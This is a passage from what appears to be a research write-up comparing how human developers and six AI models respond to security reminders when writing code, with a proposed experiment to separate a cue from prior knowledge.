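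0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

The cases where reminders fail are more informative. In the earlier model of cues and knowledge, a cue does little for someone who lacks the knowledge to use it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be an example. It gained only about one point from the reminder, and security experts who read its failed attempts found it had the largest gaps in basic defences of the six models. One model is weak evidence, especially as it also wrote the least code that worked.

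Researchers could test this properly by first measuring whether each developer and each model can recognise and fix a particular flaw, then giving them a different task, with or without a reminder. If the reminder helps mainly those who could fix the flaw, people and models both need a cue as well as knowledge. Researchers could then ask some of the developers to hold information in memory while they work, to see whether the reminder helps by making people deliberate. Models have no obvious equivalent of that memory load, so even if people and models performed very similarly in the first experiment, researchers would not know whether the reminder works the same way in both.
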